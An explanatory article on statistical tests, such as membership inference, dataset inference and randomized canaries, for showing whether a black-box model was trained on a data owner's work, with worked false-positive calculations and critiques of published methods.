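# Statistical tests with controlled error rates for whether a black-box model was trained on a dataset

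## The task, the access and the terms of a statistical test

Developers of machine-learning models collect much of their training data from the public internet and often don't disclose the sources. Someone who owns part of that data and suspects that a developer trained a model on it usually can't see the training records. She can only send inputs to the finished model and read its outputs. A statistical test for training-data use tries to establish from those outputs whether the developer used her data, while limiting the probability of accusing a developer who did not to a known maximum. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, call the goal a "training data proof", meaning evidence that would convince a third party such as a judge.

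Suppose a photographer has posted 1,000 of her pictures on her website. A company sells access to an image classifier, a model that takes a picture and returns a category such as "lighthouse" or "fishing boat". She thinks the company copied her site to train the classifier. In these tests, she is called the data owner and the classifier is called the suspect model. She has black-box access: she can see the model's inputs and outputs, but not its internal parameters (its weights) or training records. The classifier is called an honest model if its developer never trained it on her pictures, whatever other data the developer used.

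Benchmark makers have the same problem, because a high score on the standard exams used to compare models means little if the developer trained on the questions. Auditors have a legal reason to ask, since data-protection laws in Europe, California and Canada give people a right to know how others use their data (Huang, Gong and Reiter, *A General Framework for Data-Use Auditing of ML Models*, 2024). Courts have to weigh the evidence that data owners bring. In California, EVOX Productions is suing Stability AI, Runway AI, DeviantArt and others over about 104,000 car photographs, and a hearing on those three companies' motions to dismiss is due on 11 January 2027 (PayAuthors, *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit*, 2026). On 29 September 2026, a US appeals court upheld Thomson Reuters' win over Ross Intelligence in a case about a legal search engine, which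 sorts existing documents much as a classifier sorts pictures (Claims Journal, *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit*, 2026).

EVOX says its photographs appear in LAION, a family of public image datasets. The photographer with the classifier has no such dataset to search, so her evidence has to come from the model's behaviour.

### A test with ten coin tosses

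Suppose the photographer uses a design from Huang and colleagues. Before posting ten of her pictures, she makes two versions of each, with differences too faint to notice. For each picture, she tosses a fair coin to decide which version to post and keeps the other on her hard drive. Later she sends both versions of every picture to the classifier and uses its answers to compute a score for each version. The score can be any number that tends to be higher for pictures in the training set. The published version scores higher in nine of the ten pairs, and there are no ties.

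Could luck explain that? The null hypothesis is the statement that the test tries to reject. Here it is that the developer did not train the suspect model on her data (a phrase that needs more care once copies of a picture circulate). If the null hypothesis holds, nothing about the model depends on her coin tosses, and the published version is as likely to lose each comparison as to win it. The number of wins then behaves like the number of heads in ten tosses. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely sequences. Ten of them contain exactly nine heads and one contains ten, so

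P(nine or more wins) = (10 + 1) / 1,024 ≈ 0.011.

This is the p-value: the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a result at least as extreme as the one she observed.

The false-positive rate is the probability that she accuses a model that was not trained on the dataset. The significance level, written α, is the highest false-positive rate she will accept. Suppose she chooses 5%. With ten pairs, eight or more wins would occur by luck with probability 56/1,024, or 5.5%, which is over her limit, so she can accuse only at nine or ten wins. That rule has a false-positive rate of 1.1%, and no other cutoff gets closer to 5% without exceeding it.

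Power is the probability that the test detects a developer who did use the data. It depends on how strong a trace the training left. If the published version wins 80% of the time, the probability of nine or more wins is 10 × 0.8⁹ × 0.2 + 0.8¹⁰, or about 38%, so she would miss such a developer about 62% of the time. With a test this small, failing to reject the null hypothesis is therefore weak evidence that the developer did not use the data.

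She has to fix α before she queries the model. If she plans to accuse at nine wins, gets eight, and accuses anyway because 5.5% seems close enough, her real rule was "eight or more", and its false-positive rate is five times that of the rule she announced. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, explain that α is a property of a testing procedure over repeated use and does not apply to any single result. If she adjusts the threshold to fit the result, the α she quotes is no longer the false-positive rate of her procedure. The same is true if she adjusts the score or the set of pictures she counts.

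The p-value of 0.011 also does not mean that the developer has a 1.1% chance of being innocent. Suppose the developer released the classifier in 2019 and never updated it, and the photographer took her pictures in 2024. The developer is certainly innocent, but the photographer could still get nine wins out of ten by luck, and the p-value would still be 0.011. The calculation assumes innocence, so it cannot give the probability of innocence, which also depends on how likely it was, before the test, that the developer had used her pictures.

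Judges have made this mistake in written opinions. *Reference Guide on Statistics and Research Methods* (Kaye and Stern, 2025), a chapter of the manual on scientific evidence for US judges, cites a 2014 federal appeals opinion that took a p-value of 0.068 to mean a 6.8% chance that a correlation was due to chance. It also lists Supreme Court footnotes with the same error. Statisticians make it too. Lytsy and colleagues reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found the misreading in every kind of group. In one of those studies, 80% of methodology instructors wrongly answered at least one of six true-or-false questions about a significant result. An owner who takes a p-value to court should expect the other side, the judge and possibly her own expert to misstate it.

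### What the owner can see

Training lowers a model's errors on its training items. Its answers on those items therefore tend to be more confident than on similar new items, and to stay the same when the input changes slightly. The service's output determines how much of this a dataset owner can measure.

Label-only access provides the least information. The photographer uploads a photo of a lighthouse and gets back "lighthouse". That tells her very little, because a good classifier also recognises lighthouses that were not in its training set. She can learn more by uploading cropped, darkened and blurred copies and counting how many keep the label, but this multiplies the number of queries, and the service may charge for each one. Some services return the top k labels, such as the five likeliest categories in order. She can then track the rank of the correct category as she degrades the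 picture, which can change well before the top label does.

Class probabilities give much more information than labels alone. Suppose the classifier gives "lighthouse" a probability of 0.98 for the published version of a picture and 0.71 for the version on the photographer's hard drive. The loss, the usual measure of error, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer, so it is 0.02 for the published version and 0.34 for the other. With label-only access, she would see "lighthouse" for both and could not detect this difference. If the photographer does not know which category the developer assigned to her picture, she can use the entropy of the answer, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the categories and can be calculated without knowing the right answer.

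A language model instead produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and many services show only the text. An owner can then search the output for long passages of her own writing or count traces of a pattern she planted. Zhang and colleagues describe a scheme in which the owner secretly divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens and publishes text with more green tokens than usual. In their illustration, a passage contains 28 green tokens where ordinary writing would contain about nine, and the probability of that by chance is 7 × 10⁻¹⁴. Some services also reveal token probabilities, which are the probabilities the model gives to each successive token. The owner can use these to compute the loss on her exact text, much as the photographer does with class probabilities, without needing the model to reproduce any of it.

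In disputes over generative models, the most persuasive evidence is a recognisable copy of the work in the output. Because a classifier never outputs a picture, the photographer cannot get such evidence at any level of access and has to rely on small differences in scores.

### One picture or a thousand

Membership inference means guessing from a model's behaviour whether a single item was in its training set. Dataset inference pools weak signals from many items to decide whether the developer used a whole dataset. The two methods can give very different answers on the same evidence.

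Suppose a membership test flags 5% of the pictures that were in training and 1% of those that were not. If the developer used all 1,000 of the photographer's pictures, the test flags about 50 of them. If the developer used none, it flags about ten. A flag is not enough for her to be sure that the developer used a particular picture. But if the test's results on different pictures are independent, the count for a model trained on none of them varies by only about three either way, so a count of 50 gives her a strong case that the developer used the collection.

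These rates are realistic for current language models. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a controlled study of the open language model OLMo 2, compared texts that the experimenters had injected into the training data with matched texts that they had held out. At a false-positive rate of 1%, attacks on single texts caught between about 1% and 9% of the injected ones, even when the attacker had a retrained model for comparison. Pooling the pairs gave much stronger evidence. If injection had no effect, the difference within each pair would be equally likely to be positive or negative, so the experimenters flipped the signs of the differences at random 100,000 times, and no draw produced an average as large as the real one.

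The photographer's coin tosses show how adding pairs increases power. If the trace is faint and the published version wins only 55% of the time, her power with ten pairs and the nine-win rule is 2.3%. With 1,000 pairs and the same α of 5%, she can accuse at 527 wins or more, and her power is about 93%. In general, if the pairs are independent and their differences have average μ and spread σ, the mean of n differences lies about √n × μ/σ standard errors from zero, so using 100 times as many pairs makes that distance ten times as large.

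The formula holds wherever μ comes from. Suppose the photographer tossed no coins, but compared each posted picture with an unposted frame from the same shoot, having posted the better frames. A classifier that was not trained on her pictures may still be more confident about a sharp, well-composed lighthouse than about a slightly blurred one. If that alone lets the posted frame win 55% of the comparisons, the arithmetic above applies unchanged, and she accuses an honest developer about 93% of the time while reporting a significance level of 5%. With only ten pictures, she would make false accusations less often. With a collection the size of EVOX's, a bias of half a percentage point would be enough to produce a false accusation more than nine times in ten. Kaye and Stern warn judges about this effect: "With a huge sample, even a tiny effect will be highly significant."

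STAMP, a published test for benchmark makers, has exceeded its nominal false-positive rate. It compares a model's perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model, on public and private rewordings of the same questions. It pools the differences in a t-test, which assumes that they average zero for a model that was not trained on the benchmark. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) checked that assumption on models whose developers had not trained them on the benchmark. On MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, the false-positive rate reached 15.8% at a nominal 5%.

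### Before or after release

Whether the owner can rule out such a bias depends mostly on what she did before she published. Huang and colleagues call the audit passive if she uses the data as they stand, and proactive if she first embeds marks, which are changes that let her detect later use. In the ten-picture test, the probability of one half came from her own coin tosses. It therefore holds for any classifier not trained on her published pictures, however accurate, and she doesn't need to know how the developer built it. But she must base the calculation on the tosses and keep the unpublished versions secret.

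If the photographer has not marked her pictures, she must estimate how a model that was not trained on them would have scored them. She can use comparable pictures that the developer cannot have used, or other models that she knows were not trained on hers, but these substitutes can be unrepresentative, as her unposted frames were. Zhang and colleagues argue that nobody can bound the false-positive rate of membership inference on arbitrary unmarked data for large commercial models. It is less clear whether this also holds for a modest image classifier, which a data owner might be able to imitate by training her own. The photographer cannot add marks to copies that a developer has already collected, so she can use only the unmarked tests for the 1,000 pictures on her website. She can still choose whether to mark pictures she has yet to post.

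## Stating the null hypothesis and finding a source of randomness

Suppose a travel blog posted a cropped copy of the photographer's lighthouse picture. The classifier's developer never visited her website but collected pictures from the blog. The photographer has to decide whether training on the copy would count as training on her picture. A false-positive rate is a probability under a particular null hypothesis, so she has to define "not trained on the data" before she can compute the rate.

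### Near-copies and the meaning of membership

The problem rarely comes up in laboratory studies, because a researcher draws the training set at random from a fixed collection, such as the labelled pictures of CIFAR-10, and each picture is either in the training set or left out. Zhang and colleagues point out that someone testing a commercial model has no such collection. The null hypothesis could then cover every possible training set that lacks the picture being tested, including sets with a near-copy of it and sets of 2¹⁰⁰ items, and nobody can say how a model would behave across all of them.

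Near-copies in training data can strongly affect what a model reproduces. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained language models and collected 50-token sequences whose second half the model reproduced word for word when given the first half. They deleted every exact occurrence of those sequences from the training data and trained again from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them. When they also deleted partial matches, the share fell to about 1%. Many of the sequences the model could still complete had near-duplicates or shorter fragments elsewhere in the data, and others were predictable, such as counting. The team also deliberately built fine-tuning datasets that taught a model six chosen texts without containing any passage long enough to count as a match.

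In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) deal with this by counting near-duplicates as members. They choose a measure of how much two texts differ and a tolerance ε. A text is a member if the training set contains anything within ε of it, and a non-member otherwise. They criticise Liu and colleagues for treating near-duplicates as non-members, but Liu and colleagues had described such sequences as members under a different definition, so the dispute is more about what "member" means than about what the models did.

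The photographer can also set a tolerance. If she decides before testing that a cropped or resized copy counts as her picture, then the developer that used the blog did train on her data. If she means only the files on her own website, her task is much harder. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that the attacks of the time often flagged close neighbours of training items as well as the items themselves. In their hypothetical court case, an auditor presents such an attack as evidence, and the accused developer discredits it by showing its error rate on those neighbours.

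### Two worlds that differ by one removal

Zhang and colleagues narrow the null hypothesis with a thought experiment. The developer has collected a dataset D that contains the owner's data x, which can be a single picture or a whole collection. Before training, the developer tosses a fair coin to decide whether to remove x and train on the rest, D₀, or keep x and train on D₁ = D. The null hypothesis is that the suspect model f was trained on D₀, and the alternative is that it was trained on D₁. Either case could happen in practice, since a crawler can miss a page and a copyright filter can drop one. Because everything else in D is the same in both cases, the owner no longer has to consider every imaginable training set. The blog's copy stays in both datasets unless the owner has counted it as part of x.

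Let T(f, x) be the score that the test computes, such as the model's loss on x, and let S be the set of scores at which the owner accuses. Then

FPR = Pr [ T(f, x) ∈ S ], where f is drawn from Train(D₀).

Training is random because it starts from random weights and takes the examples in a random order, so the same data can give different models. In this formula x stays fixed and the model varies. To estimate the rate directly, the owner would have to train many models on D₀ and count how often her test flags them.

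*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* came close to building both worlds. It repeated the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2's pre-training with the developer's own random seed and data order, changing only the places where it inserted documents, about 0.135% of the tokens. The developer's released model served as the world without those documents. Even so, scientific papers that were never inserted became more likely under the new model, by 0.042 nats per token (a nat is a unit of log-probability), because the inserted documents included similar papers. Insertion itself added only 0.023. If the author of one of the absent papers had only compared the two models, she would have seen a clear rise and might have made a false accusation.

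*Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2026) describes this in the language of medical trials. Including an item is the treatment, and the item's score is the outcome. Each item has two potential scores, one from a model trained with it and one from a model trained without it. An observer sees only one of them, and so can estimate average effects but can't measure the effect on a single item. When a developer adds many items in one training run, each also changes the scores of the others. Statisticians call this interference, and it affected the absent papers.

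### What a false-positive rate averages over

Every false-positive rate is an average over something random, which in Zhang and colleagues' formula is the training run. To estimate this rate, a data owner needs null models, which are trained in the same way as the suspect model but without her data. This is usually too expensive for large language models. According to *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025), pre-training even one such model is often prohibitively expensive for researchers.

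Many tests average over comparison items instead. The owner keeps the one model she can query and scores items she knows were not in its training set. Cooper and colleagues give such a test for language models. If the item under test and N comparison items are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution, then an item that was not in training is equally likely to have any rank among the N + 1 scores. With 5,000 comparison texts and a target of 0.1%, the test flags a text only if it scores above the fifth-highest of them, and the false-positive rate is at most 5/5,001. This rate is an average over draws of both the comparison texts and the item. For the texts actually drawn, the rate could easily be 0.03% or 0.20%. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) limits the expected share of wrong flags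 among all flags, and *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) has a similar goal.

The remaining possibility is to average over a random choice that the owner made herself, like the photographer's coin tosses. This choice need not alter the data. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025), a developer, Alice, wants to know whether Bob derived his model, or some text, from her model. She shuffled her training data at random before training, and the test uses that shuffle to compute exact p-values. They are exact because, if Bob's model is independent of Alice's, it is also independent of the order of her data.

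These averages can differ greatly, as Zhang and colleagues show with a model they call "bad". Suppose that a classifier not trained on the lighthouse picture has a loss of 0 on it in half of all training runs and a loss of 1 in the other half. Its loss on every other picture outside the training set is always 1. The photographer accuses if the loss on the lighthouse is below 0.5, so her false-positive rate over training runs is 1/2.

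She can't repeat the training, so she tries to estimate the rate from comparison items. She queries the classifier with 1,000 pictures that she knows the developer never had. The loss is 1 every time, so she estimates a false-positive rate of 0. Another million pictures would give the same estimate, because the classifier doesn't respond to any of them as it does to the lighthouse picture. Her estimate doesn't measure the rate in the formula, which is calculated across different models for the same picture.

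The example is consistent with Cooper and colleagues' guarantee, but the guarantee doesn't help her. It covers an item drawn by the same rule as the comparison items, and such a draw would rarely produce the lighthouse, which she chose to test because it is hers. Cooper and colleagues say that a single fixed document has no false-positive rate to certify. When they examine individual books, they report only how far a passage scores above the best passage in a comparable book from after the model's training.

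### The rank lemma

The owner can bound the false-positive rate without training any models by choosing at random what to publish. Before publication, she draws x uniformly at random from a finite set 𝒳 of candidates, publishes it, and records the others. Later she computes the suspect model f's loss on every candidate and sorts the candidates from lowest loss to highest. The position of x in this order is rank(f, x, 𝒳). She alleges that f was trained on x if the rank is k or less.

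**Lemma (Zhang and colleagues).** If x is drawn uniformly from 𝒳, independently of the training data and of the training of f, then FPR ≤ k/|𝒳|.

*Proof.* Fix any model f. Its losses on the candidates are now fixed numbers, and so are the ranks. At most k candidates can have rank k or less. Because x is independent of f, knowing f does not make any candidate a likelier choice, so the probability that x is one of those k is at most k/|𝒳|. This holds for every f. The false-positive rate is an average of these probabilities over the possible models, and so it is at most k/|𝒳| too. ∎

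The proof assumes nothing about the model, but it does depend on how the owner handles ties. If several candidates have the same loss, she must either give each of them the worst rank in the group or break the tie at random. Suppose a classifier returns only labels and answers "lighthouse" for all 100 versions of a picture. An owner who gives every version rank 1 will accuse every time, whether or not the model was trained on her data. If she gives every version the worst rank, 100, she will never accuse.

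Zhang and colleagues illustrate the lemma with a news site that adds a random nine-digit identifier, say 456-844-200, to each article. There are a billion possible identifiers. If the real one is among the 1,000 with the lowest loss under the model, the p-value is at most 1,000 in a billion, or one in a million. The site can avoid computing a billion losses by drawing 999 other identifiers at random and counting how many have a loss no higher than the real one's. The p-value is then that count plus one, divided by 1,000. As before, it is exact because the real identifier is just one more random draw under the null hypothesis, but it can't go below 0.001.

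The photographer's ten coin tosses are another case, in which the tosses chose one of 1,024 possible sets of pictures to post. For any fixed classifier, if there are no ties, exactly 11 of those sets would have given her nine or more wins. So k/|𝒳| is 11/1,024, or about 0.011, the same p-value she found by counting heads.

The lemma also deals with the bad model. Put the lighthouse in a set of 100 candidate pictures, draw one to publish, and accuse only at rank 1, with ties broken at random. If the draw picks the lighthouse, an honest developer is in trouble. Half the time the classifier has a loss of 0 on it, and in the other half all 100 pictures tie and it comes first with probability 1/100, so the probability of an accusation is 50.5%. If the draw picks any other picture, that picture can come first only in a tie, with probability 0.5%. The lighthouse comes up once in 100 draws, so overall

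FPR = 0.01 × 50.5% + 0.99 × 0.5% = 1%,

which is 1/100, as the lemma says. An owner who happened to draw the lighthouse still runs a test that accuses half of all honest developers. The 1% describes her procedure, including a draw that could have gone otherwise.

### How the conditions fail

The lemma requires a uniform draw, but authors do not usually choose what to publish at random. Zhang and colleagues criticise an earlier proposal by Pratyush Maini and others, under which a newspaper would use an article's unpublished drafts as the other candidates. The final version tends to be more complete and better written than the drafts, so a language model may well assign it a higher probability without having been trained on either. The photographer's unposted frames had the same problem. An owner can avoid it by tossing coins to decide which candidate to publish.

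Randomizing the text does not make the test valid if publishing it changes the rest of the training data. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name uniformly at random from a list, so that the first book was as likely to be about Leo Osborne as about Harry Potter. A developer later removes every excerpt of the books from its training data and keeps only freely licensed text such as Wikipedia. The null hypothesis is true, because the developer has not trained on the books. But Wikipedia has many pages about Harry Potter and none about Leo Osborne, so the model will assign the published text a higher probability than the same text with the other name, and a rank test will wrongly reject the null hypothesis.

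The formula for the false-positive rate has to include what happens between publishing x and training f. The owner publishes x in a public repository, in effect the internet. Other people read it and add quotations, reviews and imitations. The developer then collects D from the repository, removes x and trains f on the rest. f still depends on x even though x was removed, so the proof fails at the step that assumes independence. To get the right rate for the Rowling test, someone would have to replace Harry Potter with Leo Osborne everywhere on the internet, undo the books' influence on popular culture, train a new model, and do the same for every other name on the list.

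### Not trained on the data, or independent of the key

The lemma therefore protects a developer whose model is independent of the owner's random choice, the key. That is a different null hypothesis from "not trained on the data", and the two come apart whenever information about the key reaches the model by another route. For the photographer's coin-toss test, the cases look like this:

| What the developer trained on | Trained on her pictures? | Model independent of her coin tosses? |
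|---|---|---|
| Pictures from her website | Yes | No, if training left any trace |
| A blog's copies of the posted versions | Only if copies count as hers | No, if training left any trace |
| Articles that describe or review her pictures | No | Yes, if both versions would have drawn the same words |
| The answers of another model trained on her website | No | Not necessarily |
| Nothing connected with her | No | Yes |

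A rejection is evidence only against independence from her coin tosses. At a significance level of 1%, a model unconnected with the tosses would produce such a result at most 1% of the time. That limit isn't guaranteed for a model whose developer never used her website. If the developer labeled its own pictures with another company's classifier, and that company had trained the classifier on hers, some preference for the posted versions might pass to the developer's model. The test could then correctly reject independence even though the developer never used her website.

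How easily the mark spreads to other sources depends on what the key controls. Rowling's imaginary draw decided the hero's name, which reviews repeat, so a model could learn it without training on the book. The photographer's tosses decide differences that nobody can see, so a written description of the lighthouse can't pass them on. Zhang and colleagues recommend such meaningless marks for this reason, and suggest hiding a random string in a web page where only a crawler is likely to read it. Exact copies still carry the mark, but this matters little if the owner has counted copies as her data from the start, since a model trained on a copy was then trained on her data. Models trained on other models remain a problem whether or not she counts copies.

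### The case against membership inference, and the replies

Zhang and colleagues conclude that membership inference "cannot give reliable evidence of data usage" in the training of production models. They are concerned with the false-positive rate over training runs. Outsiders do not know a production model's training set or exact training procedure, and even if they did, they could rarely afford to repeat the training. Comparison items cannot replace repeated training runs, because of the bad model and because items from after the training cutoff differ from earlier ones in subject and style. One attempted fix compares papers from the month before a model's cutoff with papers from the month after, when the differences are small. But the cutoff is only the date of the newest item in the training set. A developer that last collected papers a year before the cutoff would pass such a test even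 if it had trained on thousands of older papers.

They accept membership inference when the person running it controls the training. A researcher testing a privacy defence can train models with and without an item and count the errors. So can an auditor checking an implementation of differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one item can affect a model. They also accept it as a way to narrow many model outputs to a few for people to check. To prove that a commercial developer trained on a dataset, they recommend random canaries (planted strings like the hidden one above), watermarks, or getting the model to reproduce long passages of the data.

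Their argument is strongest for closed models. The OLMo 2 experimenters could train a model without their documents because the developer had published its data, code and checkpoints. An owner with that access hardly needs a statistical test, since she can search the training data for her work.

The most direct reply is *STAMP Your Content* by Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025), one of whom had made the proposal about drafts. They argue that STAMP, the test with public and private rewordings, meets Zhang and colleagues' criteria because the private versions mean the same as the public one, so any side effects of publication would affect both equally. This holds for side effects that depend only on meaning. If a blogger explains an exam question in her own words, a model that learns from the blog should assign a slightly higher probability to every rewording of the question. The argument fails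 for quotations, which repeat only the public version's wording. Rastogi and colleagues state their null hypothesis as "θ is independent of X", where θ is the model and X the dataset, and gloss it as "no membership". The gloss is wrong when a model learns from quotations of X, because the model can then depend on X without having been trained on X itself.

Their p-values are also smaller than their random choice alone can justify. In their benchmark experiments, they picked the public version at random once for each benchmark. With one public and five private versions, the lemma can't support a p-value below 1/6 from a single draw. They report values between about 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁵ or lower, which depend on the assumptions of a t-test across questions, and those assumptions failed on MMLU. If they had drawn separately for each question, as the photographer did for each picture, the lemma alone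 could have supported much smaller values. They agree with Zhang and colleagues that an owner has to add marks before she publishes, and call this "a fundamental limitation shared by existing statistical methods".

Even and colleagues liken the usual evaluation, which compares known members with known non-members after the fact, to an observational study in medicine, where patients were not assigned to treatment at random. Medical statisticians can adjust for recorded differences between the groups, and Even and colleagues derive similar corrections for membership tests, which can help when the data are already public. They tried the corrections on an image classifier and on language models. The corrections assume that among items with the same recorded features, membership is as good as random, and that each item could have been a member or a non-member. Both assumptions are harder to defend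 when a strict cutoff date separates the two groups. The corrected results also describe an attack's average performance over a population of items. The photographer, with 1,000 unmarked pictures on her website, could use the corrections to compare her pictures more fairly with ones the developer never had, but she would still not have the false-positive rate for her own pictures over the training runs that might have produced this classifier.

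## Testing a classifier on unmarked data

The photographer's 1,000 pictures are already online, and she tossed no coins before she posted them, so she can only compare how the classifier treats them with how it treats other pictures. The best-known method of doing this for classifiers is dataset inference. *Dataset Inference* (Maini, Yaghini and Papernot, 2021) introduced it for a slightly different dispute, in which a company has trained its own model on private data and suspects a competitor of copying the model or the data.

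### From distances to a p-value

A classifier divides the space of possible pictures into regions, one for each category, and the decision boundary is where the regions meet. Training tends to move the boundary away from the training pictures but has no such direct effect on new pictures, so new pictures lie closer to the boundary on average.

An owner who can see only the model's labels can estimate the distance with a procedure called Blind Walk. She picks a random pattern of small changes to the pixels and adds it to the lighthouse picture repeatedly until the model no longer labels it "lighthouse". The total change is one estimate of the distance. She repeats this with ten patterns from each of three noise distributions, which gives her 30 estimates per picture. A hundred pictures take up to 30,000 queries. Maini and colleagues also tried a version that uses the model's internals, and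 to their surprise Blind Walk often worked better.

A small neural network then turns the 30 numbers into one score. To train this network, the owner needs a model that she knows was trained on her data. The company in the original dispute uses its own model. The company measures distances on that model for its private pictures and for public pictures from outside the training set, then trains the network to give the private pictures low scores and the public ones high scores. The photographer has no classifier, so she would first have to train one on her pictures.

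She then repeats the measurements on the suspect model, using equal numbers of her own pictures and held-out pictures. Let Δμ be the average score of the held-out pictures minus the average score of hers. A two-sample t-test divides Δμ by its standard error, which is how much Δμ would typically vary with the choice of pictures. She makes an accusation if the result is too large to attribute to that choice.

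The first results included a test on CIFAR-10 that used only ten of the owner's pictures. The p-value was about 10⁻¹⁰ for a model of a different design trained on the owner's data, and 0.675 for a model that had not been trained on it. Maini and colleagues reported that in most of their scenarios, an owner could make an accusation at the 1% significance level by revealing fewer than 50 pictures.

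### Equal averages are not innocence

The null hypothesis of this t-test is that the suspect model gives the two groups of pictures the same average score. (Strictly, it is that the held-out average is no higher.) That is a statement about two groups of pictures and one model, and it does not mention training. The gap that the owner measures has two parts:

Δμ = effect of training on her pictures + gap that would exist without it + chance.

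If the developer never used her pictures, the first part is zero. The t-test accounts for the third part but doesn't remove the second, so the significance level limits the chance of wrongly accusing the developer only if the second part is also zero. *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models* (2025), which applies dataset inference to image generators, also warns that the t-test can produce a false positive if the two sets come from different distributions.

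The null hypothesis can also be true when the developer did use the data. If the developer also trained on the held-out pictures, training raises the distances in both groups, and the gap between them may vanish.

Maini and colleagues supported their method with a simplified model in which the second part is zero by assumption. Each item has a label y of +1 or −1, a signal that is the same for all items with that label, and D coordinates of random noise with variance σ². A linear classifier passes once over m training items. Its weights on the noise coordinates are then the sum of the items' own noise, each multiplied by its label. An item's margin, meaning how far it lies on the correct side of the boundary, is a constant plus the product of its noise with that sum. For a new item, this product averages zero. For a training item, the sum contains the item's own noise, and noise multiplied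 by itself is positive. So

average margin of training items − average margin of new items = Dσ².

An honest developer's model was trained on neither the owner's items nor the held-out ones, and both come from the same distribution, so the expected gap is zero. Here, "equal averages" and "not trained on the data" are the same hypothesis.

### The critique

Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*, attacked the method first in this simplified model and then in experiments. They assume that the owner queries k items from each group and accuses if the gap exceeds Dσ²/2, halfway between the values expected for an honest and a dishonest developer. Then

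FPR = 1 − Φ( √(kD) / (2√(2m)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With D = 10 and 50,000 training items, the rate is 49% for ten queried items and still 31% for 10,000. The original proof had avoided this problem in two ways. Its formula matches the one above when the owner queries her entire training set, and its success rate approaches 100% only as D grows. Szyller and colleagues show that when the signal is weak, a large D ruins the classifier: with D = 1,000, its accuracy on new items is at most 62%.

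The theorem is less of a problem for a t-test, which sets its cutoff from the standard error instead of using the halfway cutoff. In this simplified model, that keeps the false-positive rate at the chosen 5% for any k, but the small sample reduces the test's power. With 10,000 items, the expected gap for a dishonest developer is one standard error, and the test detects it about 26% of the time. With ten items, the power is barely above 5%.

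A second theorem covers neural networks. If two networks with the same structure are trained on different samples from one distribution, then with probability at least one half their expected margins differ by at most some ε. If ε is small, this shows only that the test can't distinguish the owner's model from an honest developer's. It might flag both as trained on the owner's data, or neither. In that case the theorem doesn't support the inference by Szyller and colleagues that the test will flag honest developers' models at least half the time.

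Their experiments are much stronger evidence. They randomly split the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures in half. The owner trained a model on one half, and an independent developer trained a model of the same design on the other. The 10,000 official test pictures served as the held-out data. The owner then ran the original authors' code on the developer's model, using ten of her pictures and label-only access. The developer had used none of her pictures, but the average p-value was about 10⁻⁸. Revealing more pictures, up to 100, strengthened the false accusation.

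The table gives averages over five runs from the experiments by Szyller and colleagues. The last row comes from a separate experiment, in which the owner had the full training set.

| What the suspect model learned from | Owner's pictures used? | p-value, CIFAR-10 | p-value, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner's half | Yes | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻³⁰ |
| The other half | No | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻² |
| The held-out pictures | No | 0.46 | 0.67 |
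| The owner's full set, with adversarial training | Yes | 0.15 | 0.43 |

The third row helps explain why the original results looked so good. According to Szyller and colleagues, Maini and colleagues trained their honest control model on the same public pictures they used for comparison. Those pictures should therefore lie farther from the model's boundary than the owner's pictures do, which pushes the gap in the developer's favour. With Blind Walk, the gap for this control was negative in both studies. An honest developer in a real dispute wouldn't have that advantage, because the owner would try to choose held-out pictures that the developer never had.

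On CIFAR-10, the gap Δμ was 1.62 for the owner's own model and 1.14 for the honest one, so about 70% of the gap appeared without any training on her pictures. On CIFAR-100, the share was about 18%. The remaining difference suggests that the scores carry some information about training. The t-test fails to use this information because it compares the gap with zero. Calibrating on null models instead compares it with the gap that honest models show.

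### Two honest parties with similar data

Szyller and colleagues attribute this to the shared distribution. Two models trained on different samples of the same kind of picture learn similar boundaries, so the owner's pictures lie nearly as far from the boundary of a model that wasn't trained on them as from the boundary of the owner's model.

This can't be the whole explanation. The t-test compares two groups of pictures on one model, and the honest model had trained on neither group. If the groups had been exchangeable, their average scores should have been about equal, and a p-value of 10⁻⁸ would have been almost impossible. Something other than training must have separated them. The official training and test pictures may differ slightly, or pictures in one half of the training set may have near-copies in the other half. The scoring network had also learned from the same two groups it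 later helped to compare, which may matter. Szyller and colleagues tried two changes to this network but left the problem open. Giving it more varied data produced an average p-value of about 10⁻¹¹, and making it larger produced one of about 10⁻⁷.

In a real dispute, the cause would often be plainer. Suppose a stock agency sells pictures of the photographer's stretch of coast, taken in the same light and from the same cliffs, and the developer has licensed all of them. The classifier now classifies lighthouses of this kind with high confidence. The photographer, unaware of the agency, takes her held-out pictures from a friend who works on another coast. Her own pictures lie farther from the boundary than the friend's, and the t-test correctly rejects equal averages. She wrongly concludes that the developer took her pictures. Both sides obtained their data honestly, and the test has detected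 that the developer's pictures resemble hers more than her friend's do.

Szyller and colleagues point out that two companies may, for example, buy synthetic financial data about the same region from one vendor, or build models for the same narrow field. They conclude that dataset inference suits only an owner whose data have a clearly unique distribution. Even a unique style is not quite enough for the photographer, because nobody else's pictures can then serve as a fair comparison. She has to use her own unposted pictures, which she had reasons not to post.

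### A developer who escapes

The last row of the table shows the opposite error. Developers use adversarial training to defend a model against manipulated inputs. They replace each training picture with a slightly altered copy designed to fool the model, so that it learns to resist small changes. This also changes the distances that Blind Walk measures and makes the scores of training pictures and new pictures hard to tell apart.

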